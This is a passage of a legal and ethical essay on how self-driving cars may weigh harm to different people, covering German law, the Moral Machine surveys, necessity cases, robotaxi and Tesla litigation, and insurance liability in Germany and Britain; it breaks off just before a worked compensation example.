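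The advance argument is also hard to square with the aircraft judgment. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would ever be on a hijacked plane. The Act would arguably have lowered everyone's risk, since the passengers were likely to die in any case and the people on the ground were not. The same reasoning would therefore have saved the Act. Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist on the Commission, argues in the Technical University of Munich's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies* that the cases differ because the plane contains real people whom we can identify, while a programmer doesn't know the victims. But by the time the car swerves, its victim is also a real and visible person.

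Von Ungern-Sternberg draws a better distinction. The aviation statute let the state take particular lives directly, whereas a rule that counts people distributes the risks of road traffic, which society already accepts, so as to protect as many lives as possible. She thinks such a rule respects dignity because it does not systematically favour any kind of person, and who is protected depends on the accident of being in a larger or smaller group. The example of the schoolchildren suggests that being in a larger group is not wholly accidental, but it is much closer to chance than being old or female.

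She also points out that German law counts lives in other situations. Courts punish the killing of several people more severely than the killing of one, and doctors at a disaster try to save as many patients as they can. Keeping a car on course is also a choice, because its engineers knew that it would sometimes hit a group that way.

The Commission replies that each individual is "sacrosanct" and owes nobody the sacrifice of his life. This claim doesn't depend on anyone's odds beforehand, so showing that everyone's odds improved doesn't refute it. The vaccination analogy also fails here, because nobody chooses which patient suffers a vaccine's side effects, whereas the planner would select the lone pedestrian for being alone.

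The case for counting people seems strongest when everyone is already in the car's path and the planner is comparing probabilities, and weakest when the car would have to leave the road and endanger someone who was safe. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers it lawful, though not compulsory, to keep the car in its lane, or at least on the roadway, in a dilemma. More people might die under that rule, but pedestrians on the pavement would know that no car would be programmed to hit them there.

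Counting the people harmed is too crude on its own because it ignores how badly each is hurt. Lütge says a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several. A planner that multiplies probability by harm already takes severity into account.

Kirchmair makes a legal case for counting lives under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 protects the right to life, but the Convention, unlike the German constitution, doesn't expressly guarantee human dignity. He argues that Article 2 obliges states to take precautions against deaths as well as not to kill, which on the roads means having effective rules, such as alcohol limits. Any rule for dilemmas will interfere with someone's right to life. If the state forbids cars to minimise deaths, it lets the larger group die, and if it requires them to, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. Choosing at random leads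 to more deaths overall, and having no rule leaves the decision to manufacturers. He concludes that since the state can't avoid responsibility, its duty to protect life may favour the option with the fewest expected deaths.

Kirchmair admits that the exceptions listed in Article 2 do not support his argument, because they concern situations such as self-defence and riots. He relies instead on *Finogenov*, a case about the Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces pumped gas into a hall full of hostages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of potentially lethal gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair sees a parallel with cars that shift the probability of harm. He concedes one main difference, that the gas was meant to save the people it endangered, while a swerve endangers one person to save others.

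He concludes that Article 2 "arguably neither prohibits nor prescribes" minimising deaths, that states have some discretion, and that only a ruling from the Strasbourg court would settle the matter. Even if he is right, German courts could still forbid counting lives under their own constitution, because the Convention sets only a minimum standard. The argument matters more for countries without Germany's strict doctrine of dignity.

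### Whether age may count

The best argument for using a trait concerns age. A child who dies at eight loses perhaps 75 years of life, and a person who dies at eighty loses perhaps nine. If death is bad largely because of the life it takes away, the child's death is the greater loss, and a car's priority rule should not ignore that difference. Unlike sex or race, age also changes. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that protects the young could treat people equally over their whole lives. Health economists call a related idea the "fair innings" argument.

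The argument has drastic results when a planner applies it. With those round figures, a 10% risk of killing the child is an expected loss of 7.5 years of life, and a 40% risk of killing the eighty-year-old is an expected loss of 3.6. The car would steer towards the older person even though it was four times as likely to kill someone that way. It would do so until her risk was more than eight times the child's.

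The Constitutional Court had already rejected the principle that people with less time left to live deserve less protection in the aircraft case. If passengers with minutes to live have full protection, a pensioner with nine years left must have it too. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that an eighteen-year-old and an eighty-eight-year-old each have one vote, although the younger voter will live with the results far longer, and that German courts do not punish killing a young person more harshly than killing an old one.

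These replies show that German law is consistent, but they are weaker as ethical arguments. Giving an older voter a full vote does not kill a younger one, and how severely to punish a killer is a different question from whom to save when only one person can survive. The philosopher Patrick Lin goes further in *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), a collection on self-driving cars. He writes that choosing by age would seem to be the same evil as choosing by race, religion or sex, even if people can invent reasons for it. But by saying "invent" he assumes what he needs to prove. Age, unlike race, gives some reason to think that one death is a greater loss, even if that reason is not good enough.

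A more damaging objection is that remaining years don't depend on age alone. On average, women live longer than men, rich people longer than poor people, and healthy people longer than the chronically ill. A planner that maximised years of life would have to favour women, the rich and the healthy, and few people who want to save the child want that. The whole-life version avoids this by counting only the years someone has already lived. But it would disadvantage people who are already old when the rule comes in, even though they never had its protection when they were young.

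If a car may not use numbers or personal traits to decide whom to harm, it can still choose at random, which gives each person the same odds. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites the American draft lottery for Vietnam as a precedent. She also notes that critics said its results were skewed, probably because the organisers had not mixed the balls properly. Lin worries that a coin toss means choosing between lives without any deliberation, when there may be reasons to prefer one, however distasteful.

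### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants was an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and covers more than 2.3 million people.

Each player saw 13 scenes in which a self-driving car would kill one of two groups, with one to five characters in each, and clicked the outcome they preferred. One scene was completely random. The software drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two scenes each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. It also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each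 factor changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over the others.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger characters than the older ones, choosing the younger about three times in four. The preference for sparing women was weak but appeared in nearly all countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular players differed in how strong their preferences were, but no group reversed any of them.

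Awad and colleagues noted that the result on age "clearly clashes" with rule 9 of the German code. They warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but did not conclude that lawmakers should let cars favour children. They also acknowledged that the players were self-selected and that, in the game, players knew with certainty who everyone was and who would die.

Another problem is that players could not choose equal treatment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put simpler questions to 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations. Half had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the original results. For example, 87.7% would save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, as 97.9% did for men and women and about 80% did for children and elderly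 people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about number. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal traits.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The two unequal options contained the word "kill" and the equal one did not, although a car that treats people equally still kills someone. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each factor after the game, with equality at the midpoint. Equality was the most common setting for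 sex but not for age or number, where players still wanted to save younger people and larger groups. However, the software had positioned each slider according to the player's earlier forced choices, which may have influenced where people left it.

The two teams therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests. People generally want a car to ignore sex and to save the larger number of people. They disagree about age, or at least their answers change with the question. The public's objection to the German ban is about children. The public differs most clearly from the German code on offsetting victims against one another.

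Whether any of this should guide the law is a separate matter. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that preferences are facts about people, and that combining many such facts does not establish what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that one of the original researchers had described the aim as purely descriptive, but others soon proposed using the answers to automate decisions or to test whether an algorithm acts morally. Bigman and Gray consider a version of the game in which people must choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build cars that share it.

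Kirchmair objects that philosophers invented trolley cases to explain why our judgments change when small details change, so a survey that averages over the details discards the part that interested them. He would still not ignore a strong and well-measured public preference, since people have to accept the cars on their streets. Surveys seem useful for showing lawmakers which rules will need explaining, but they should not override constitutional rights, which would protect very little if they gave way to majority preferences.

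Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) uses the original nine factors. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generates 10,000 scenarios and measures how far each model's preferences are from the human averages of 2018. A model that gave age no weight would score worse on this measure. A model could therefore become more "aligned" while moving further from German law, which requires self-driving cars to ignore age.

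### Cases that no rule foresees

One difficulty with all these rules is that someone must write them before the crash. The Commission's examples of an oil spill and a power failure illustrate this for the rule that puts people before property. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking has a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian, while swerving into a parked road tanker has a 1% chance of causing a fire that kills twenty people. Swerving is worse, with 0.2 expected deaths against 0.1 for braking, but a car that treats the tanker only as property will swerve. The Commission accepted that minimising injuries consistently requires estimating the injuries that follow from damage to property.

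The reply that a workable rule is better than a refined one no car can follow is reasonable but limited. Most of the property beside a road is fences, hedges and parked cars. A car that tried to guess what every tanker contained would sometimes guess wrong and hit a pedestrian to avoid an empty tanker. Engineers can also add exceptions for hazards that a camera can recognise, which would fit the rule's purpose of protecting people.

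Better sensors will not resolve every exception, because people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how to weigh the harms. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks, for example, whether a car may risk a minor injury to save a unique cultural site, and whether a 50% risk of serious brain damage is worse than a 10% risk of death. She wants parliament to set the gradations.

This objection applies less to the ban on using traits because the car needs less information to follow it. As Bigman and Gray observe, a car can treat people equally either by ignoring age and sex or by not detecting them, at least if engineers control what the planner uses. The ban will still sometimes lead to results that most people hate, such as a car hitting a child because the risk to an old man was one percentage point higher. But a rule with an exception for children would have to specify how much extra risk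 to an adult is acceptable to protect a child.

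## How courts have dealt with unavoidable harm and self-driving crashes

No court appears to have ruled on how a self-driving car weighed one person against another. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025), a study of German accident liability, leaves it to judges to decide which features of a person a car may consider, if such a case arises. Judges could draw on the long history of trials of people who killed or injured one person to save another, though those cases involved humans choosing under pressure. They could also draw on a series of crashes involving automated cars that courts and regulators have dealt with since 2018, but those disputes have been about what the software detected, who was supervising it and what the company disclosed.

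### Necessity as a defence to killing

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving four people in an open boat with almost no food or water. On about the twentieth day the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens. The survivors ate the body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* the court accepted that the survivors would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, but it convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder, holding that necessity does not justify killing an innocent person. The Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

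The two men had weighed lives in much the way that Germany's Road Traffic Act now forbids. Parker was the weakest person in the boat, and they had talked about having families to support. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" He also objected that the defence would let the person who benefits from a killing decide whether it was necessary. A carmaker that programs its cars to favour their passengers has a similar conflict of interest.

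In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), an American judge proposed a rule for choosing who should be sacrificed. The crew of an overloaded lifeboat had thrown more than a dozen passengers into the sea. The judge told the jury that sailors who weren't needed to work the boat should have been sacrificed before any passenger, and that people in equal positions should have drawn lots. The jury convicted Holmes, one of the sailors, of manslaughter. In the English case *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), Lord Coleridge refused to follow the judge's view on drawing lots.

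English judges have since made a narrow exception. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, because both would soon have died if they had stayed joined. Only the stronger twin could survive alone, so the surgeons did not have to choose which twin to save. The case is therefore of limited help in deciding what a car should do when it could hit either of two people.

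### Unlawful acts without culpability

German criminal law asks first whether an act was unlawful and then whether the person who committed it was personally to blame. The English court treated these as one question. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act in an emergency is lawful if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. A railway official may therefore divert a runaway train into a flock of sheep to save passengers, but not into a person, because on the prevailing view no number of lives outweighs another life. Under section 35, someone who kills to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them acts unlawfully but is not punished.

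The distinction also affects the victim, who may fight back against an act that the law merely excuses but has no right of self-defence against a lawful one.

Two hypothetical cases have shaped the German discussion. In one, from 1915, the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop but can still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. He asked whether a court could punish the driver for steering into one of them when another would have died instead. According to Kirchmair, Kohler's answer was "certainly not".

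The criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published the second case in 1951. A freight wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and races towards a standing passenger train. An official switches it onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he foresaw. Section 34 doesn't make this lawful, because lives cannot be weighed against each other, and section 35 doesn't excuse it, because the passengers are strangers to him. Most scholars would still not punish him, relying on an unwritten excuse for someone in a tragic situation with no acceptable option.

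Little case law supports this excuse. After the Second World War, doctors who had handed psychiatric patients over to the Nazi killing programme told courts that they had cooperated to save the rest. Many of these claims turned out to be lies. When courts could not rule out that a doctor had faced a real conflict, some let the doctor go unpunished, but only up to 1949.

If Welzel's official had left the points alone, he would have acted lawfully, however many passengers died. In *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The switchman 4.0"), Wörner considers a variant in which five people are inside the runaway wagon, which is heading for a munitions train, and five workers are on the siding. The official still may not divert the wagon, because he could lawfully harm the workers only to protect a substantially greater interest. If the wagon is a driverless car, the five people inside are its passengers.

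### Drivers in a sudden emergency

Drivers in an emergency rarely have time to weigh their options, and courts don't expect them to. Under the American "sudden emergency" doctrine, a court compares a driver with a reasonable person facing the same emergency. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber climbed into a New York taxi and told the driver to go. The driver braked and jumped out, and the moving taxi mounted the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court found that the driver was not negligent.

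German civil courts get to similar results through the idea of an "unavoidable event", an accident that even an ideal driver could not have prevented. It frees a vehicle's keeper (the person who runs it, usually the owner) from liability to other motorists. Schwartz collects several rulings:

- **Federal Court of Justice, 1984:** a motorcyclist swerved away from a car to save his own life and damaged another car. The court held that a very careful and quick-witted driver would have done the same.
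- **Federal Court of Justice, 1986:** a driver swerved to avoid a deer, skidded and hit an oncoming car, and his passenger died. A reaction need not be the right one if it is understandable in sudden danger, though the court sent the case back for more facts.
- **Erfurt Regional Court, 2001:** when a child runs into the road without warning, the resulting accident is unavoidable for the driver.
- **Koblenz Higher Regional Court, 2006:** a driver who had been speeding could not rely on a conflict of duties.

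The 1984 case shows why this leniency doesn't carry over easily to software. German civil law lets people damage someone else's property to escape a much greater danger, but they must pay for the damage if they acted deliberately. The motorcyclist did not have to pay under that rule because he had acted by reflex. A planner that compares two paths and picks the one that hits a parked car is not acting by reflex.

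Schwartz makes a similar argument about the word "unavoidable". In a dilemma, some injury is unavoidable, but the injury to the person who was hit is not, because the car could have hit someone else. He concludes that the keeper of a driverless car should pay even if the software did what section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires, since keepers are liable for the danger their vehicles create and not for wrongdoing.

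Since 2002, keepers in Germany have not been able to use the unavoidable-event defence against pedestrians and cyclists. An injured pedestrian can therefore recover her losses, usually from the keeper's insurer, without anyone examining how the car's planner weighed harm to her. This is good for victims, but it also means that German courts may seldom have a reason to look at the planner's weights.

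The Koblenz ruling supports Koopman's objection to robotaxi companies calling their crashes "unavoidable". If a self-driving car was going too fast for its surroundings, a German court could find that the car caused the emergency, as the Koblenz court did with the speeding driver.

### The programmer's position

Under all these doctrines, courts judge a person after the act, and most of the doctrines are lenient because the person acted under the pressure of the moment. Kirchmair objects that they address the wrong question for self-driving cars. Deciding whether to punish Welzel's official means judging one man's past act, but a rule for cars has to be set in advance for everybody. Excusing the official also doesn't mean that other officials, or machines, legally should do as he did.

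In Wörner's example, five teenagers run into the road in front of a self-driving car. Oncoming traffic blocks one side, and swerving to the other would kill a mother and her child. Wörner argues that a human driver who swerved would act unlawfully but might be excused, while a programmer who knowingly wrote the instruction to swerve would have no excuse, because he made the decision calmly and in advance. She concludes that a lawful program would not swerve, and the five teenagers would die. She concedes that this is unsatisfying, but she thinks that anyone who wants a different result must openly give up the principle that lives cannot be weighed. She also rejects programs that favour the car's occupants over uninvolved people.

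The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the Ethics Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, appeals to permitted risk. He argues that society accepts some danger from useful technology, and that a manufacturer that does what it reasonably can to limit the danger should not be guilty of the deaths that remain. Wörner accepts this for errors that survive careful programming, such as a car detecting a dilemma where there is none, but not for a deliberate instruction to steer towards someone.

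Thomas Weigend argues instead that the programmer is forbidden to program the car to kill either the teenagers or the mother and child, and cannot obey both prohibitions. Since the law can't require the impossible, either program would be lawful, and so would one that chose at random. Wörner replies that the programmer can obey both prohibitions by writing no instruction, because only rescuing the teenagers requires one, and a duty to rescue does not override the ban on killing.

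This reply is hard to accept because keeping the car in its lane is also a choice, and on a bend it takes constant steering. The difference between acting and letting things happen makes sense for a man standing beside a lever, but it means much less when one program controls every movement of the car.

Wörner is more persuasive in arguing that the programmer has no excuse, since nobody who approves a weighting rule at a desk can claim to have panicked. However, the programmer can use the Ethics Commission's argument about lowering everyone's risk in advance. Welzel's official could not use that argument, because he knew which three workers he was going to kill.

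German courts have not had to choose between these views, and no programmer appears to have faced charges over such an instruction. A learned planner would make prosecution even harder, because nobody wrote an instruction to swerve. Intentional killing would be very hard to prove, so the remaining charge would be negligence in training or testing the system.

### From Aschaffenburg to San Francisco

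A much-discussed German accident happened in 2012 in Alzenau, near Aschaffenburg. A driver had a stroke and lost consciousness with his hands still on the wheel. The car's lane-keeping system kept it on the road, and it drove into the town at high speed and killed a woman and her child. Without the system, the car would probably have left the road before reaching them.

The accident is known mainly from Hilgendorf's writing, not from a judgment. The legal question was whether the manufacturer was negligent in selling a system that could not detect an unconscious driver. Hilgendorf treats the accident as a permitted risk, provided that manufacturers keep improving such systems. By keeping the car on the road, the system in effect moved the danger from the driver to the family, although no software compared the two.

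On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB found that the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, although Wörner describes the car as having overlooked her. The system repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

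The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's inattention and criticised Uber's poor supervision of its drivers. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case therefore concerned detection and supervision.

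Uber's software did contain a rule for unavoidable harm. If hard braking could still prevent a collision, the car would brake hard. If not, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, without using full braking to soften the impact. The rule concerned one potential victim, so it did not rank people. But it would presumably be illegal in an approved driverless car in Germany, where section 1e requires a system designed to reduce harm as well as avoid it.

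*Nilsson v. General Motors* involved something closer to a choice between road users. In December 2017, a test car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, began to change lanes in San Francisco. According to Cruise's report to the state, a minivan in the other lane slowed and the gap closed, so the car moved back to the centre of its own lane. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who was passing, collided with it and fell.

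Nilsson sued only for negligence in January 2018, claiming that the car itself had driven carelessly. In its report, Cruise blamed him for passing before it was safe. A court could have considered whether the software had detected Nilsson at all, and whether it had given him enough weight compared with the minivan. The parties settled within months, and no court ruled on either question.

Cruise's more serious crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car stopped and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response to a crash, and dragged her about six metres. The software had not accurately located her, so it was not trading her safety against anyone else's.

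The legal consequences were mostly about disclosure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report that left out the dragging.

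### The Tesla verdicts

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot must keep watching the road, so the trials have been about how to divide responsibility between the driver and Tesla. Tesla won the early trials. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury found it not at fault after Justine Hsu's Model S veered into the central divider of a city street (Nayak and Schneider, 2023). Hsu had claimed negligence, fraud and breach of contract.

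That October a jury in Riverside, California, also sided with Tesla, in what Fortune (2023) called the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot. The plaintiffs said the system had made Micah Lee's Model 3 swerve off a highway at 65 mph and hit a palm tree. The crash killed Lee and badly hurt his two passengers. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, took the verdict as a sign that juries were accepting Tesla's argument that drivers are ultimately responsible.

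In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, a federal jury held the manufacturer partly liable. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers about its limits. On 1 August 2025 the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. With punitive damages, Tesla's share came to $243 million. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* opens with that figure. Tesla contested the verdict.

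The jury had to decide whether Tesla should have foreseen and prevented a driver's inattention. Nobody suggested that Autopilot had chosen to hit the couple instead of someone else. Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver in 2026 after a Model 3 crashed into her home in Katy and killed her. This claim, too, is about defective driver-assistance design.

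### The robotaxi disputes of 2026

The main robotaxi disputes of 2026 have also been about perception and caution. Apart from the Santa Monica investigation, the clearest example involves construction sites. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after several drove past ramp closures into areas where people were working (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, after further encounters on Highway 101, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

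Other disputes have had even less to do with the planner. Bode, a writer for the technology site Techdirt, reports that the federal regulator is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab complies with vehicle safety standards. In London, a Waymo car collided with a motorcyclist in June, and many people online blamed the software. Waymo told the journalist James O'Malley (2026), of the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, that an employee had been driving the car manually. An investigator has to find out whether the planner was in control before asking how a car weighed anyone's risk.

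There are practical reasons why the way cars weigh harm to different people hasn't come up in court. A plaintiff needs only one convincing defect, and a failure of detection is much easier to explain to a jury than a number in a cost function. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Fortune (2020) that well-established principles should decide these cases, and listed questions such as whether a wheel had fallen off, a stop sign had been miscoded or the lidar had failed. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, expects courts to keep deciding cases individually under ordinary product liability until legislators write clearer rules. From July 2026 California also lets the police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, but a citation for running a red light doesn't involve the weights a car assigns to people.

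Settlements and arbitration keep other cases from reaching a judgment. *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, an Advocate Magazine article for plaintiffs' lawyers, warns that Waymo's terms of use send account holders' claims to a private arbitrator. A passenger who believed the car had sacrificed her to spare a pedestrian would probably have to take her claim to arbitration, where the decision would not bind later courts. A pedestrian with no Waymo account could go to court.

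### How a weighting rule could enter a case

The victim's most direct claim would be that the car broke a statute. Under German civil law, people who culpably breach a law meant to protect others must pay for the resulting damage. Schwartz counts the Road Traffic Act's duties for keepers of driverless cars among such laws, and a court could well include the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. The victim would then have to show that the forbidden weighting caused her injury, which is harder than showing that it existed.

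Suppose, with invented numbers, that one manoeuvre exposes an eighty-year-old woman to a risk of 0.12 and the other exposes a thirty-year-old man to a risk of 0.10. A planner with equal weights steers towards the man. A planner that counts her risk at three-quarters of its value scores it as 0.09 and steers towards her, so the weighting caused her injury. But if her risk had been 0.08, both planners would have steered towards her, and her claim would fail because the weighting made no difference, even though the second planner broke the law.

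In Britain and the United States, where no statute bans such weighting, a victim would more likely claim a design defect. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and a planner with equal weights is an obvious alternative. But that planner might not be any safer overall, so a court that compares total risks and benefits could miss the defect.

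Schwartz thinks German product liability law should free a manufacturer from liability if its software causes the least harm and follows the ban on using personal characteristics. If a manufacturer had to pay damages whatever its car did, it might save money by programming the car to kill two old people instead of one young person, because damages for the young victim would probably be higher. The victim could still claim damages from the car's keeper.

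A court would have to judge such software by the information available to the software before the crash. If a car takes a 10% risk of killing one person to avoid a 90% risk of killing another, and the first person dies, Schwartz sees no defect. He is less sure about a choice between 40% and 60%, or between six people at low risk and two at medium risk. In those cases, a court might be unable to check whether the decision was right.

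Code without an age variable might still be found discriminatory. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had to protect disabled people from being disadvantaged in triage, the choice of which patients to treat when there are too few intensive-care beds. Schwartz reads the ruling as barring both direct and indirect discrimination, and he considers a car that gives slow walkers a different risk estimate because they are less likely to get out of the way. A lawyer could argue that such a car indirectly weighs age and disability. The analogy is imperfect because the ruling was about parliament's duties and because a doctor, rather than software, makes the decision in triage.

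Any of these claims would depend on finding out what the planner was built to do. In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff could ask for the cost function, the training objectives and the company's internal tests during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The company would probably try to keep them confidential as trade secrets.

European claimants have had weaker legal tools, but a new EU product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It presumes a defect if a company refuses, or if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Whether the ban on weighting is such a requirement is debatable, because the ban concerns who gets hurt rather than how many people do.

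A false statement to a regulator could also be a violation in itself, as it was for Cruise. If a manufacturer told a regulator that its cars ignored age when its own tests showed otherwise, the regulator could act on that statement without finding a crash in which the weighting of age had decided who was hit.

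## How insurers pay for and price injuries

Insurers settle most road accident claims without going to court. Germany and Britain have extended this arrangement to self-driving cars, so victims there can collect without proving that the car drove badly. Victims get their money sooner, but the insurer has little reason to find out how the planner weighed one person's risk against another's.

### Who pays in Germany

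Suppose a driverless taxi swerves to avoid a pedestrian who has stepped out between parked vans, and breaks a cyclist's leg. Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's current text, the taxi company, as the car's keeper, must pay for any death, injury or damage caused by the car's operation, whether or not anyone was at fault. The main defence is force majeure. According to *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service, a software error does not normally count as force majeure because it is part of the ordinary risk of running the car.

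Vehicles that can't go faster than 20 km/h are usually exempt from this strict liability, but driverless ones are not, so the operator of a slow driverless shuttle is liable too. A company that carries paying passengers cannot exclude or limit its liability for injuring them.

The keeper must also buy liability insurance. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter* (1965), the compulsory insurance law, requires the policy to cover the keeper, the owner, any driver and, for a driverless car, the technical supervisor in the control centre. The cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. If nobody disputes liability and she has stated the amount of her losses, the insurer must make a reasoned offer within three months, and it owes interest if the offer is late. If the insurer disputes the claim, it must explain why within the same three months.

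The policy doesn't have to cover the manufacturer, so after paying a claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. *Autonomes Fahren* reports that such attempts often fail because software faults are hard to prove and claimants have limited access to the system's data.

Under the Road Traffic Act, a car's keeper must store certain records after an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve, and must disclose what a claimant needs to pursue a claim. The records include the car's position, speed, acceleration, software version and any commands sent from outside. They do not include the other paths the planner considered or the score it gave each one. An insurer could therefore learn from these records that the car swerved, but probably not how heavily the planner had weighted the risk to the cyclist.

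These steps are still untested for commercial driverless cars in Germany. On 27 April 2026 the federal motor transport authority told the parliamentary researchers that no vehicle in the country had an operating licence for driverless use.

### Who pays in Britain

In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer directly liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The Act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, so Tesla's Autopilot doesn't qualify. As the Act stood in April 2024, the car also had to be on a list kept by the transport secretary.

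The car need only have caused part of the accident. The cyclist could claim from the taxi's insurer even though the pedestrian also contributed by stepping into the road. People insured under the policy can claim too, so the owner of a private self-driving car that hits a wall can recover money for her injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

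An insurance policy may exclude the policyholder's own injuries if she made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update she knew was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay a stranger whom the car injures as a result, but it can recover the money from her, as far as the policy allows.

Once a judgment, an arbitration award or a binding agreement has fixed the amount, section 5 lets the insurer recover from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, a repair shop or another driver. But the Act does not create a new kind of liability for manufacturers, so the insurer has to show negligence or a defect under ordinary law, as the victim would have had to.

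### Why the car's choice rarely comes up

In both countries, the cyclist only has to show that the car injured her and what the injury cost. If the car had stayed in its lane and hit the pedestrian, he would have had to show the same things, but he might have received less, because both countries reduce compensation for victims who were partly at fault, but in Germany the mistakes of children under ten around moving cars don't count against them. The insurer may therefore treat the two possible victims differently, but only because of how they behaved before the crash.

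The planner's weights could matter when the insurer tries to recover its payments from the manufacturer. But the insurer, like a plaintiff in court, will usually have easier arguments to make, and the weights have little effect on how much it pays overall. If a planner wrongly counts a cyclist's risk at half the value of a pedestrian's, for example, more of the insurer's payments will go to cyclists and fewer to pedestrians, but the total may hardly change.

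An insurer that covers a whole fleet could still demand a planner's test results as a condition of cover, which no single victim could do. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, reports that Waymo has teamed up with the German insurer Allianz, which could put Allianz in a position to make that demand.

### How age and income change the amount

Once it is clear who pays, the amount depends heavily on the victim's age and income. Under the Road Traffic Act, an injured person can claim medical costs, lost earnings, the cost of extra needs such as care, and a fair sum for pain and suffering. After a death, relatives can claim funeral costs, the financial support the dead person would legally have owed them, and a payment for grief, but nothing for the loss of the life itself.

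The example below uses invented figures to apply these German rules to three people. The child is eight and has two parents. The worker is 40, takes home €3,000 a month, and has a spouse and two children. The pensioner is 80, widowed, and has two adult children. None of them was at fault.

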